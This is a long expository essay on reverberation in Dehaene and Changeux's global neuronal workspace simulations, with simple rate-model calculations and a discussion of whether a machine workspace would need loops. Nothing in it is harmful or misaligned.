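# What reverberation does in global neuronal workspace models, and what a machine workspace would need

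## The global neuronal workspace and the question about its loops

The global neuronal workspace is a hypothesis about what happens in the brain when a person notices something and can say so. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Jean-Pierre Changeux, a neurobiologist, developed it with several co-workers from the late 1990s onwards, largely through computer simulations. On this hypothesis, a content becomes conscious when it enters a network of neurons with long-distance connections, and so becomes available to many parts of the brain that otherwise work separately. In the simulations, this happens through activity that runs from sensory areas up to higher areas and back down in closed loops, and continues for a while after the stimulus has gone. This circulating activity is called reverberation. It seems to do several things for the network, and it is not obvious that all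 of them need a loop. This matters for judging whether an artificial system could have a workspace too.

### Many processors and one exchange

The workspace idea is older than its neuronal version. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book, taking the basic design from computing. Baars (2005) recounts in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* that Allen Newell and his co-workers had found that specialised programs sharing a "blackboard" could together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Baars proposed that the brain is organised similarly, with many specialised processors working unconsciously in parallel and a single exchange of small capacity that lets one of them pass its result to the rest.

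In his theatre metaphor, the bright spot on the stage stands for whatever is conscious at the moment, and the audience in the dark stands for the expert networks that receive it. When a person sees a face, visual cortex identifies it, but remembering the meeting later takes the hippocampus, and an emotional response may take the amygdala. Neither the hippocampus nor the amygdala seems to support conscious contents directly, but what a person consciously sees influences both.

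Unconscious processors can perceive a stimulus, process its meaning and prepare a movement without the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, describe experiments in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before showing that number, the experimenters flashed another one too briefly for anyone to see and hid it behind a masking image. The unseen number still sped up the answer, and did so more the closer it was in value to the visible one. It also produced measurable activity in motor cortex. Dehaene and Naccache tentatively propose that conscious processing is needed to hold information actively over time, combine mental operations in a new way, and start an action on one's own initiative.

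### The neuronal version

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, gave the theatre metaphor an anatomical basis. They divided the brain into two computational spaces. The first contains specialised processors, whose neurons have mostly local or medium-range connections. The second, the workspace, consists of neurons with long axons that send signals to similar neurons in distant areas and receive signals back. These workspace neurons are spread across many areas, more densely in some than in others. Dehaene and colleagues expected to find most of them where the second and third layers of the cortex are thick, as in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

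*Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a short general-audience account of a later simulation, gives the example of someone deep in thought who walks straight into a parking meter. Light from the meter reaches the walker's eyes whether or not the walker notices anything, and bottom-up connections carry activity from early visual areas to higher areas that process whole objects. Top-down connections carry activity from the higher areas back towards the sensory ones.

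If the walker is paying attention, the response of the higher areas travels back down and strengthens the sensory activity that caused it, which drives the higher areas harder still. Beyond a certain point this process amplifies itself, and the brief local response suddenly becomes strong activity across all areas of the workspace. This jump is called ignition. The meter now occupies the workspace, and information about it is available to many specialised processors at once, which is called broadcast. The walker can then step aside, warn a companion or remember the spot. If the walker is distracted, a train of thought already occupies the workspace, and the visual response to the meter fades without ignition.

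### The first simulation: a task that needs effort

The 1998 simulation dealt with mental effort and was not presented as a full model of a conscious workspace. It still shows most clearly what workspace units are for, because the same network performed some tasks with them and others without them.

The task was the Stroop test, in which a person sees a colour word in ink of another colour, say "green" in red ink, and has to name the ink colour. Reading the word is a strong habit that interferes with this. The simulated network had four input units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names. Direct connections led from each word and each colour to its name, and the connections from the words were stronger. The workspace units sat above these processors, with random, patchy connections to and from them.

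Signals from above had a special role. The activity of an excitatory unit $i$ followed the rule

$$S_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(S_i^{\mathrm{asc}} \cdot F(S_i^{\mathrm{desc}})\big),$$

where $S_i^{\mathrm{desc}}$ is the sum of the unit's inputs from higher levels, $S_i^{\mathrm{asc}}$ is the sum of all its other inputs, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that keeps activity between 0 and 1. The function $F$ equals 1 when nothing comes from above. It rises towards 2 when the descending signal is strongly positive and falls towards 0 when it is strongly negative. The workspace therefore acted on the processors like a set of volume controls: it could roughly double an input or turn it down to nothing.

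The network first performed two easy tasks, naming a colour with no word present and reading a word in a conflicting ink. Neither needed the workspace. The second task shows that conflict between responses does not by itself require a workspace. The word and the ink required different answers, but the stronger word pathway activated its naming unit first, and inhibition between the naming units suppressed the other response.

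After trial 20 the rule changed without warning, and the network had to name the ink colour and ignore the word. It kept reading the words and made a series of errors. Each error raised a vigilance signal that made the workspace units more excitable. Each error also weakened the excitatory connections among the active workspace units, so the failed pattern broke up and another could replace it. This search lasted about 30 trials. The pattern that survived amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units, and strong mutual excitation among its units kept it active between trials.

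From then on, any lapse in workspace activity immediately produced an error, because the strongest existing pathway led to the wrong answer and nothing in the stimulus indicated which pathway to prefer. The workspace had to hold the rule and reset the volumes accordingly. With enough practice, reward gradually strengthened the direct connections from colours to names and weakened those from words, until the processors could do the task alone and the workspace became inactive.

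Even plain colour naming required workspace activity when the network had to respond after the stimulus had gone. The paper gives this result only one paragraph, but it deserves more attention. The task involved no conflict and no habit to override, so the workspace only had to sustain activity, which it did through mutual excitation between workspace and processor units and within the workspace itself. The first simulation therefore already contains two separate reasons for needing a workspace, and a task can have one without the other.

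### Three criteria for conscious access

In a 2004 chapter, Dehaene and Changeux gave three criteria that information must meet to become conscious: active firing, long-distance connectivity and dynamic mobilisation. Dehaene and Naccache had already explained the reasoning behind these criteria, with examples of what each one excludes.

Active firing means that neurons must represent the information by their present activity. The brain works out where a sound comes from partly by the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears, and it codes that difference in the lengths of nerve connections. People hear the location but have no access to the delay, because a length of wiring is not a pattern of firing. (Researchers now dispute whether holding something in mind always takes ongoing firing.)

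Long-distance connectivity means that the neurons must have connections both to and from workspace neurons, since no loop can form otherwise. The brainstem circuits that control blood pressure may lack these connections: they process information continuously, but we can't access it through introspection.

Dynamic mobilisation means that the loop has to start running. Dehaene and Naccache illustrate this with a very small network, offered only as an aid to intuition. In it, processors pass activity along a chain, and one of them also has a two-way connection with a distant workspace. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain but barely activates the workspace. A slightly longer burst causes a sharp transition, after which the workspace and the connected processor keep each other active. The short burst corresponds to the unseen number in the experiment above, which reached motor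 cortex but left no reportable trace.

The criteria require different things of the loops. Active firing concerns how neurons code the information and does not itself require loops. Long-distance connectivity requires the loops to exist, and dynamic mobilisation requires activity to circulate in them. A machine with two-way paths between its parts could satisfy an analogue of the connectivity criterion without ever reverberating.

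All of this concerns access, meaning whether a content is available for report, memory and the control of action. Dehaene and Naccache also postulate that this global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state, but others reject this. *Event-Related Potential Evidence for Involuntary Consciousness During Implicit Memory Retrieval* summarises the position of the philosopher Ned Block, who separates access from phenomenal consciousness, such as the difference between experiencing red and experiencing green. A rival account, recurrent processing theory, holds that visual cortex does all the perceptual organisation that conscious vision requires, with only some modulation from the frontal cortex. The simulations cannot settle this dispute because they produce only patterns of firing, which can show at most whether a stimulus would have been reportable. An artificial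 system that reproduced everything in them would have access in the same sense, but whether it had experiences would still be an open question.

### What the loops do, and whether only loops can do it

The natural way to separate the effects of reverberation from those of the rest of the network is to cut the loops, for instance by setting the strength of the top-down connections to zero, and see what is lost. A job of the loops is an effect on the network's behaviour that disappears when someone cuts them without replacing them.

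Three such jobs recur in the simulations. The first is amplification, which makes a weak input produce a strong response. If the loops do this, a faint stimulus that used to ignite the workspace will leave only a faint trace after the cut. The second is maintenance, which keeps a representation active after its input has ended. Without it, activity would stop when the stimulus stops, or soon afterwards. The third is competition, in which one representation suppresses its rivals so that only one holds the workspace at a time. Without it, two contents could stay active at once.

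Published simulations come close to performing this test. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, first stimulated a single column of simulated cortex and thalamus and found that its firing dropped back as soon as the stimulus ended. They then joined several columns by long-distance connections, and a long enough stimulus set off activity that lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the long loops sustained activity in the larger network. But the two networks also differ in size and in the number of areas. The single column has short loops of its own, which were too weak to sustain activity at the chosen settings, so a loop's strength evidently matters as well as its presence.

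Broadcast is the purpose of the workspace, but it is not on the list of jobs that reverberation does. Sending a selected content to many receivers requires outgoing connections, which need not form loops. In the brain, however, the same long axons may carry the broadcast and close the loop, in which case cutting them would destroy both. The simulations do little to separate the two, because Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache (2011) state in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* that they assumed the broadcast of the winning representation to further areas and did not simulate it.

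If an effect disappears when the loops are removed, that shows the loops produced it in that network, but not that only loops could produce it. A computer can keep a number in a register indefinitely without any looping activity, and a few lines of code can pick the largest of several values and discard the rest. If loops matter only for what they do, a machine might do the same things without them and still have a workspace.

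Much in the theory's own literature supports this reading. Dehaene and Naccache warn that it would be a "category error" to reduce consciousness to low-level neural properties without stating what these achieve at the cognitive level. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy define a global workspace as a functional hub in a population of loosely coupled signalling elements, and apply the term to computer programs as well as brains. One such program, IDA, negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by e-mail. According to Baars, its core was a workspace that distributed the messages' content to many small specialised programs.

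However, a functional definition can be too broad. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* points out that the bloodstream also pools information from many sources, in the form of hormones and other signalling molecules, and delivers it to cells all over the body. By a loose enough standard, it is a workspace. Blood carries hundreds of signals at once without any of them shutting out the others, but this rules it out only if the definition requires competition. Even a definition that doesn't require neurons therefore has to specify which functions a workspace must have.

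Recent work on artificial networks has not settled this question. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which proposes a way to measure ignition in language models, lists recurrent, self-amplifying activity as an architectural requirement for abrupt ignition, along with a shared broadcast medium, competitive inhibition and limited capacity. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) starts from the problem of coordinating specialised systems around common content, and attributes recurrent amplification specifically to the neuronal account. It instead requires that the rest of the system can drive the candidate workspace and that the candidate's activity affects the rest of the system in return. This condition requires a round trip, but the signal need not keep circulating.

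Most language models in wide use are transformers, networks in which activity passes through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last, each time the model produces a piece of text. Within one such pass, no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) starts from a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who observe that a stack of this kind can imitate a looped network for as many steps as it has layers. They say they do not know whether depth in a transformer resembles recurrence in a brain closely enough to support the same workspace functions.

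## The simulated network and the path of a stimulus through it

Most of the evidence on what reverberation does comes from a single simulated network used in two papers. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003) used it in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* to study what happens when two stimuli arrive in quick succession. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used it again, with some additions, to study how a stimulus interacts with ongoing activity. Sergent (2005) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, that the network covers only part of the workspace hypothesis.

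Each unit of the 1998 Stroop network had an activity level between 0 and 1 and no realistic timing. The later network consists of model neurons that fire individual spikes, with delays and synapses based on physiology. Its activity therefore unfolds on a scale of milliseconds, and researchers can compare it with recordings from animals.

### The model neuron

The main variable of each neuron is its membrane potential $V$, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. Without any input, $V$ settles near −67 millivolts (mV). If it rises past −48 mV, the neuron fires a spike, which reaches other neurons after a short delay. $V$ then drops to −80 mV, and the neuron cannot fire again for 4 milliseconds. Between spikes, $V$ changes according to

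$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_{\mathrm{leak}}(V - V_{\mathrm{rest}}) - I_{\mathrm{AMPA}} - I_{\mathrm{NMDA}} - I_{\mathrm{GABA}} - I_{\mathrm{SRA}} - I_{\mathrm{input}} - I_{\mathrm{neuromodul}}.$$

The constant $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right pulls $V$ back to its resting value with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so the effect of a single brief input on the voltage fades within a few tens of milliseconds. Firing that continues much longer than this without a stimulus needs another source of excitation.

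The next three terms are currents from synapses. AMPA and NMDA are two types of receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and GABA is its main inhibitory transmitter. $I_{\mathrm{SRA}}$ is the spike-rate adaptation current, which builds up in a neuron that keeps firing, inhibits it, and eventually ends the reverberation. $I_{\mathrm{input}}$ is the stimulus, which only some neurons at the bottom of the network receive.

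$I_{\mathrm{neuromodul}}$ represents vigilance. It is the combined effect of several systems deep in the brain that release acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin and make neurons in the cortex and thalamus more excitable. It carries no information about the stimulus. Because the equation subtracts every current, a negative value raises the voltage, so a more negative $I_{\mathrm{neuromodul}}$ means a more vigilant network. Dehaene and Changeux varied it between 0 and −2 microamperes per square centimetre. If the leak were the only other current, a value of −1 would raise the resting voltage by 10 mV, about half the distance to the firing threshold. The 2003 simulations used a value of roughly −1 throughout.

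The equation above omits two further currents, which make a neuron's voltage oscillate 30 to 45 times a second when vigilance is high enough. Dehaene and Changeux also built a version without these currents, in which each neuron's firing threshold fluctuated at random. The two versions differed little once several areas were connected, so the choice between them seems unimportant. Dehaene and Changeux also state that the oscillations play no computational role in the model. The version with oscillations is deterministic, so a second run from the same starting state produces the same spikes. This allowed the researchers to replay activity with one stimulus added.

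### Columns and areas

The neurons form columns, each representing a small patch of cortex and the part of the thalamus connected to it. The thalamus is a structure in the middle of the brain that passes sensory signals on to the cortex. Each column has 120 neurons in four groups: one in the thalamus, one in layer IV of the cortex, where input from below arrives, one in the layers above layer IV and one in the layers below it. Each group has 20 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons. Where the design allows connections between two groups, each pair of neurons has a 60 per cent chance of being connected.

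Excitation within a column can travel in a circle, from the thalamus to layer IV, then to the upper layers, the lower layers and back to the thalamus. The delays along this route add up to 15 milliseconds. With the time that neurons need to reach their threshold, one circuit takes about 25 milliseconds, or 40 circuits a second. When Dehaene and Changeux used neurons that did not oscillate by themselves, these local loops still turned random firing into a rhythm of roughly 40 cycles a second. The local loops therefore affect the network's behaviour, but setting a rhythm is not one of the three jobs (amplification, maintenance and competition).

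The full network has four areas in a hierarchy, from A at the bottom to D at the top. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that A and B might correspond to areas that process visual input quickly, such as the primary visual cortex, and C and D to association areas in the temporal, parietal, frontal and cingulate cortex. Each area has two columns, one for each of two possible stimuli. Columns A1, B1, C1 and D1 represent the first stimulus, and A2, B2, C2 and D2 the second. The eight columns contain 960 neurons in total.

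### Fast connections up, slow connections down

The connections between areas differ according to their direction:

| | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| Start in | upper layers of an area | upper and lower layers of an area |
| End in | layer IV of the next area up | upper and lower layers of every area below |
| Receptor | AMPA | NMDA |
| Transmission delay | 3 ms | 8, 11 or 14 ms, depending on the distance |
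| Time constant of decay | 2.4 ms | 40 ms |

A bottom-up spike has a quick, brief effect on the next area only. A top-down spike arrives later, but its effect lasts much longer. Area D sends top-down spikes directly to C, B and A. The top-down connections are strongest between columns for the same stimulus. Another set, half as strong, goes to all columns of the lower areas, including those for the rival stimulus.

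NMDA receptors have another property that matters here: their effect depends on the voltage of the receiving neuron. The model multiplies the strength of each NMDA synapse by

$$m(V) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.280\,e^{-V/16.1}},$$

with $V$ in millivolts. For a neuron at rest, at −67 mV, this factor is about 0.05. At the firing threshold of −48 mV it is about 0.15. The current also shrinks somewhat as the voltage rises, which offsets part of the gain, so the same top-down signal delivers roughly twice as much current to a neuron on the verge of firing as to one at rest. A neuron that the stimulus is already exciting therefore benefits most from a signal from above. For this reason Dehaene and colleagues describe the top-down connections as mainly modulatory: they mostly strengthen activity that has some support from the senses. They present the division between AMPA and NMDA as one possible implementation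 among others.

In the later network, a signal from above can also start activity, because it adds a current of its own. In the 1998 network, it multiplied a unit's other inputs, so it had no effect without them. Dehaene and Changeux found that at high vigilance the later network sometimes ignites without any stimulus. Firing then almost always starts in area D and spreads down to C, B and A, although the lower areas tend to fire less. Vigilance presumably makes up for the missing stimulus by bringing neurons closer to their threshold and making their NMDA synapses more effective.

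All connections between areas are excitatory. Inhibitory neurons reach only neurons in the same layer of the same area, in either their own column or the rival one. Their connections to the rival column are five times as strong as those within their own. In the 2003 design, rival columns inhibit each other only in areas C and D, not in A or B. Dehaene and colleagues chose this because one stimulus can interfere with another even when the two appear in different places or when one is a sound and the other an image, which suggests that the conflict arises after the early sensory stages. The network therefore suppresses rivals through short local connections, and the long loops can contribute only indirectly, by keeping one of the two columns active.

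### The wave up and the wave back

Suppose the network is moderately vigilant and the first stimulus is a 40-millisecond current injected into the thalamic neurons of column A1. These neurons fire and excite layer IV of the same column, which excites the column's upper layers. Spikes then travel to layer IV of B1, through B1's upper layers to C1, and in the same way to D1. The transmission delays along this route add up to 20 milliseconds, but the wave of activity takes longer because neurons at every stage need time to reach their threshold.

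This wave produces the first peak of firing in each area as it passes. The peak needs no signals from higher areas, and its duration depends on how long the stimulus lasts. A very short stimulus produces only a brief pulse that travels up through the areas and dies away.

If the stimulus is long and strong enough, the higher areas become active enough to affect the lower ones. Neurons in D1 send spikes back to C1, B1 and A1, while C1 sends spikes to B1 and A1, and B1 to A1. The longest of these paths, from D1 to A1, has a delay of 14 milliseconds. Because the stimulus has just excited the neurons that receive these spikes, their NMDA synapses are more effective. The renewed firing in A1 drives B1, C1 and D1 again, and they keep exciting A1. According to Dehaene and colleagues, about 80 milliseconds after the first burst this produces sustained firing in all the neurons that code the stimulus.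 Meanwhile, inhibition in areas C and D lowers the voltage of the rival neurons, moving it further from their firing threshold.

This return of activity produces a second peak, which is especially clear in area A. Unlike the first peak, it does not grow in proportion to the stimulus, and it can continue long after the stimulus has ended. The two peaks let us tell from a single area's firing whether the network has ignited. For a stimulus close to the ignition threshold, most of the variation between trials is in the second peak.

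Researchers have found a similar pattern in monkeys trained to report what they saw. Dehaene and Changeux cite recordings from the primary visual cortex and the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The neurons' first response was the same whether or not the animal reported the stimulus, but a later, sustained response appeared only with stimuli it could report. This supports the two-wave account, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because several of the recordings came before the 2003 simulation and its designers knew of them. The recordings also don't show where the late activity comes from, since a loop within the visual cortex could produce a second peak too.

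### Two ways of taking the loops away

Removing connections to see what changes is easy in the simulation, unlike in a monkey. Dehaene and Changeux did this in two ways, and together the results show fairly clearly where the reverberation comes from.

The first test used an isolated column, whose local loops were too weak to keep it firing once the stimulus had ended. Since that column has only an eighth of the full network's neurons, its size might also explain the result. To address this, Dehaene and Changeux kept all eight columns in the second test and disabled only the top-down connections. The stimulus still produced the first peak in area A, but the second peak disappeared, and the duration of the activity again depended only on the duration of the stimulus. Without top-down connections, a large network with several areas therefore behaves much like an isolated column.

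They also weakened the top-down connections without removing them, or reduced the number of neurons that had them. Ignition was still possible, but it required a longer stimulus. Beyond a critical point, no stimulus, however strong, could cause ignition. The loops can therefore vary gradually in strength and still have an all-or-none effect on any one stimulus.

The disconnection result is the best evidence in either paper that long loops sustain activity in this network. However, cutting the top-down connections also removes all slow excitation, because only those connections have NMDA synapses. Excitatory connections within a column use only AMPA, so an isolated column has no slow excitation either. The loss of slow excitation could matter a great deal, because the effect of an AMPA synapse decays with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds, while a circuit through the column takes about 25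 milliseconds. Very little of the excitation from one round is left when the next one arrives. NMDA synapses, with a time constant of 40 milliseconds, can bridge that gap.

Both tests therefore leave open whether the activity lasts because it travels between distant areas or because some of the synapses involved are slow. Giving the top-down connections fast receptors would help to separate these explanations, as would adding slow receptors within an isolated column. The distinction also matters for machines, because a component whose state decays slowly can hold a signal without feedback from a distant component.

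A similar test in animals would be harder. Dehaene and Changeux propose recording from the visual cortex while temporarily cooling or inactivating distant areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The model predicts that this would affect the second peak but leave the first intact. But each representation in their network has six separate top-down links between its four areas, and a real brain has far more. Dehaene and Changeux note that experimenters may be unable to interrupt all the loops at once, and would then see only a higher threshold for ignition. A second peak that survived such an experiment would therefore not be strong evidence against the model.

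### What the network leaves out

Each area has one column per stimulus, so A1, B1, C1 and D1 all represent the same thing, and the signal changes only in strength and timing as it passes between them. In a real visual system, successive areas extract increasingly abstract information, from edges to objects to meanings. The network can therefore show how a representation gains or loses access to the higher areas, but not how a brain forms that representation.

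The network also has no task and does not learn. Its connections are fixed, and it processes every stimulus in the same way, whereas a person can follow an instruction to ignore one. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, explain this by distinguishing two types of simulation. Models such as the 1998 Stroop network perform whole tasks and learn from reward, but their units are abstract. The 2003 and 2005 models include detailed physiology but perform no specific task. Changeux and Dehaene say they have not found it possible to build a useful model of whole tasks from spiking neurons and columns.

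As a result, neither type shows the whole process. The 1998 network needs sustained activity to name a colour after the colour has disappeared. In the later network, sustained activity has a realistic time course, but no response has to wait for it and no other process uses the information it preserves.

Area D has no further areas to send its signals to, which is the most important omission for the workspace hypothesis. The network contains none of the processors for speech, memory or movement that should receive the content. Changeux and Dehaene only assumed that area D was in contact with other workspace areas, and both original papers leave the spread of information across the brain to a larger or more complete model.

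The simulations therefore do not show broadcast, which has to be inferred from them. Area D sends signals to several areas, but only to those that supplied the content and the areas that compete with them. Since the network cannot report anything, Dehaene and colleagues used the firing rate in area C or D as a measure of whether a person could have reported the stimulus. This is reasonable if strong, lasting activity in those areas makes a content available elsewhere, but that is part of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

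Because the model leaves out the receivers, it is also hard to say why broadcast should need ignition. When the stimulus was close to the threshold, the first wave reached area D in most trials, and in some of these no ignition followed. If area D had been connected to processors for speech and memory, they too would have received a short burst of spikes about the stimulus. The hypothesis implies that such a burst is too weak or too brief for them to use, which may well be true of neurons that need sustained input before they respond. But a receiver that stored the first signal it got would not need the second peak.

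## Why one loop can amplify, hold and select: a small calculation

The spiking network has so many parts that it is hard to see why the same connections strengthen, prolong and select activity. A much simpler model makes the reason easier to see. It is only an illustration, not something Dehaene and his co-workers proposed. It reduces the population of neurons for one stimulus to a single number, their average firing rate $r$.

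### One number for gain and duration

Suppose the population excites itself, directly or by way of other areas, and also receives an input $I$. Its rate follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + wr + I.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time constant with which activity decays without the loop, say 20 milliseconds, and $w$ is the strength of the loop. If $w = 0$, the rate settles at $I$ and, once the input stops, falls to 37 per cent of that value in 20 milliseconds.

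Now let $w$ lie between 0 and 1. An input of 1 produces activity of 1. The loop returns a fraction $w$ of that activity, then a fraction $w$ of what it returned, and so on. The total is $1 + w + w^2 + \dots = 1/(1-w)$, which is the gain. The loop also slows the decay. The first two terms on the right of the equation combine to $-(1-w)r$, so the time constant becomes $\tau/(1-w)$.

| Loop strength $w$ | Gain | Time constant |
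|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 ms |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100 ms |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 ms |

Both formulas depend on the loop only through $1-w$, so adjusting the loop to set either amplification or maintenance also determines the other.

The gain also takes time to build up, so brief inputs receive little of it. With $w = 0.95$, an input of strength 1 that lasts 40 milliseconds raises the rate to about 1.9, roughly double the 0.86 it would reach without the loop. The same loop amplifies a lasting input 20-fold.

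The time constant depends on $\tau$ as well as $w$, which matters for whether slow synapses or long loops sustain activity in the spiking network. A unit with $\tau = 100$ milliseconds and no loop holds its activity exactly as long as a unit with $\tau = 20$ milliseconds and $w = 0.8$, but the unit without a loop has a gain of 1. Slow decay can therefore maintain activity without amplifying the input.

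Long durations require precise tuning. If $w$ rises by 5 per cent from 0.95, the time constant increases from 400 milliseconds to 8 seconds, and if $w$ falls by 5 per cent, the time constant drops to about 205 milliseconds. At $w = 1$ activity no longer decays, and above 1 it grows without limit. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) nevertheless proposed that the brain uses a mechanism of this kind to remember where the eyes are pointing, and that learning keeps the feedback precisely tuned. Such a circuit can hold any value along a continuous range.

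### From a graded response to a switch

Ignition is abrupt, and nothing in the linear equation is. To get a jump, replace the proportional response by a step:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + H(wr + I - 0.5),$$

where $H$ is 1 if the expression in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. Set $w = 1$ and remove the input. If the rate is 0, the loop returns 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the unit stays off. If the rate is 1, the loop returns 1, and the unit stays on. A system with two stable states under the same input is bistable.

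An input weaker than 0.5 has no effect on a silent unit, however long it lasts. A stronger one makes the rate climb towards 1 as $1 - e^{-t/20}$, with $t$ in milliseconds. Once the rate has passed 0.5, the loop can drive it towards 1 without the input, but if the input stops before then, the activity dies away. The input must therefore last longer than $20 \ln 2$, or about 14 milliseconds, for the activity to continue after it stops.

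A weaker loop requires a longer input, about 36 milliseconds at $w = 0.6$ compared with about 9 at $w = 1.4$. At $w = 0.5$ or below, the unit never stays on after the input ends. The same happened when Dehaene and Changeux weakened the top-down connections of the spiking network. The small model suggests that a loop and a threshold are enough to produce this effect, regardless of the details of the simulated neurons.

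The switch needs no precise tuning, because any $w$ above 0.5 holds the rate at exactly 1. But it doesn't retain the strength of the input. Inputs of 0.6 and 6 leave the unit in the same state, whereas the linear loop preserves the difference until the activity fades.

With a step response, the step amplifies the input and the loop only holds the activity. Without the loop, an input of 0.6 still drives the rate towards 1, but only for as long as the input lasts. Neurons in a real population have different thresholds, so their combined response is closer to an S-shaped curve. The loop then amplifies too, because it increases the curve's steepest slope from $s$ to $s/(1-ws)$. For example, a slope of 0.8 becomes 4 when $w = 1$. Once $ws$ exceeds 1, the curve splits into two stable branches, and the loop has turned the graded response into an abrupt switch.

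Nothing in the model yet turns the unit off. In the spiking network, spike-rate adaptation turns units off, and one more variable can imitate it. Let $a$ follow the rate with a time constant of 300 milliseconds, and subtract $ga$ from the input to the step, where $g$ is the strength of the adaptation. For a unit that has just become fully active, $a$ grows as $1 - e^{-t/300}$. With $w = 1$ and $g = 1$, the unit switches off when $a$ reaches 0.5, after $300 \ln 2$ or about 208 milliseconds. If $g$ is below 0.5, the adaptation never becomes strong enough to switch the unit off.

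The 208 milliseconds fall within the range that Dehaene and Changeux reported for the spiking network, but the match is not evidence for either model, because the 300 milliseconds are an arbitrary choice. The calculation is more useful for showing how the duration depends on loop strength and adaptation. Strengthening the loop to $w = 1.2$ extends the activity to about 361 milliseconds, while doubling the adaptation at $w = 1$ shortens it to about 86.

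### Two units and the difference between them

Competition requires at least two populations. Give each linear unit self-excitation $w$, and let each inhibit the other with strength $b$:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + wr_1 - br_2 + I_1, \qquad \tau\,\frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + wr_2 - br_1 + I_2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the circuit multiplies the difference between the inputs by $1/(1-w-b)$. Adding the equations shows that it multiplies the sum of the inputs by $1/(1-w+b)$. The circuit selects to the extent that it amplifies the difference more than the sum.

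| Self-excitation $w$ | Mutual inhibition $b$ | Gain for the difference | Gain for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.77 |

When the inputs are 1.1 and 1.0 and both kinds of connection are present, the rates settle at 2 and 1, so a 10 per cent advantage becomes a factor of two. With self-excitation alone, they settle at 2.75 and 2.5, so activity is stronger but the advantage is still 10 per cent. With inhibition alone, they settle at about 0.88 and 0.74, which increases the relative advantage slightly but weakens both.

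Selection is slow for the same reason the single loop was. With $w = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, the difference settles with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, while the sum settles with a time constant of 29 milliseconds.

If $w + b$ exceeds 1, the difference grows until one unit falls silent, since firing rates cannot be negative. With $w = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, the same two inputs leave the unit with input 1.1 at 2.75 and the other at 0. But if the unit with input 1.0 is already active when the input of 1.1 arrives, it inhibits the other unit enough to keep it silent, even though its own input is weaker.

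This circuit still contains a loop when $w$ is zero. When one unit becomes more active, it suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition in return. This works like self-excitation, and if $b$ is greater than 1 it can produce a single winner on its own. In the spiking network, rival columns inhibit each other locally, so cutting the long top-down connections corresponds to lowering $w$ while leaving $b$ unchanged.

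### Amplification without the delay

The link between gain and duration holds for a population that excites itself, but other circuits break it. Murphy and Miller described one in 2009, which they called balanced amplification. It has an excitatory population with rate $r_E$ and an inhibitory one with rate $r_I$. In the simplest version, each population acts on both with the same strength $w$, and the input goes to the excitatory one:

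$$\tau\,\frac{dr_E}{dt} = -r_E + w(r_E - r_I) + I, \qquad \tau\,\frac{dr_I}{dt} = -r_I + w(r_E - r_I).$$

Subtracting the equations cancels $w$. The difference $r_E - r_I$ behaves like a unit with no loop: it settles at $I$ and decays in 20 milliseconds. While it lasts, it drives both populations with strength $w$, so the excitatory rate settles at $(1 + w)I$. A small imbalance between excitation and inhibition thus produces a large response in both populations, and this response does not feed back into the imbalance.

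With $w = 4$, the balanced circuit has a gain of 5, the same as the self-exciting unit with $w = 0.8$. Once the input stops, the balanced circuit's excitatory rate takes about 39 milliseconds to fall to 37 per cent of its value at that moment, while the self-exciting unit takes 100 milliseconds. At a gain of 20, the balanced circuit takes 42 milliseconds and the self-exciting unit takes 400. The balanced circuit's decay time never exceeds about 43 milliseconds, however large the gain.

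The balanced circuit needs strong connections and a great deal of inhibitory activity, which cancels most of the excitation. It also needs the strength of that inhibition to be precise. At a gain of 5, the inhibition can be up to 25 per cent too weak before activity runs away, and at a gain of 20 only about 5 per cent. In the self-exciting unit, $w$ can be too strong by the same margins, so the balanced circuit is faster but no more tolerant of this kind of error.

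Balanced amplification shows that a circuit can amplify a signal without maintaining it, but it still depends on recurrent connections, and cutting them would abolish the gain. The brain may well use this mechanism. *Active filtering*, a review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, points out that sensory responses in living animals end within a few tens of milliseconds after the stimulus does, as balanced amplification predicts. But a circuit without loops would also respond quickly, so timing alone cannot show which mechanism is at work. There is also evidence for self-excitation. *Nonlinear transient amplification in recurrent neural networks with short-term plasticity* cites findings that excitatory neurons with similar preferences tend to connect to each other in both directions.

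### Holding a signal without sending it back

A network can maintain activity without feedback. *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* (Goldman, 2007) showed this with a chain of stages, each receiving its input from the one before. *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network* (Goldman, 2009) developed the idea further, challenging the earlier view that persistent activity requires positive feedback.

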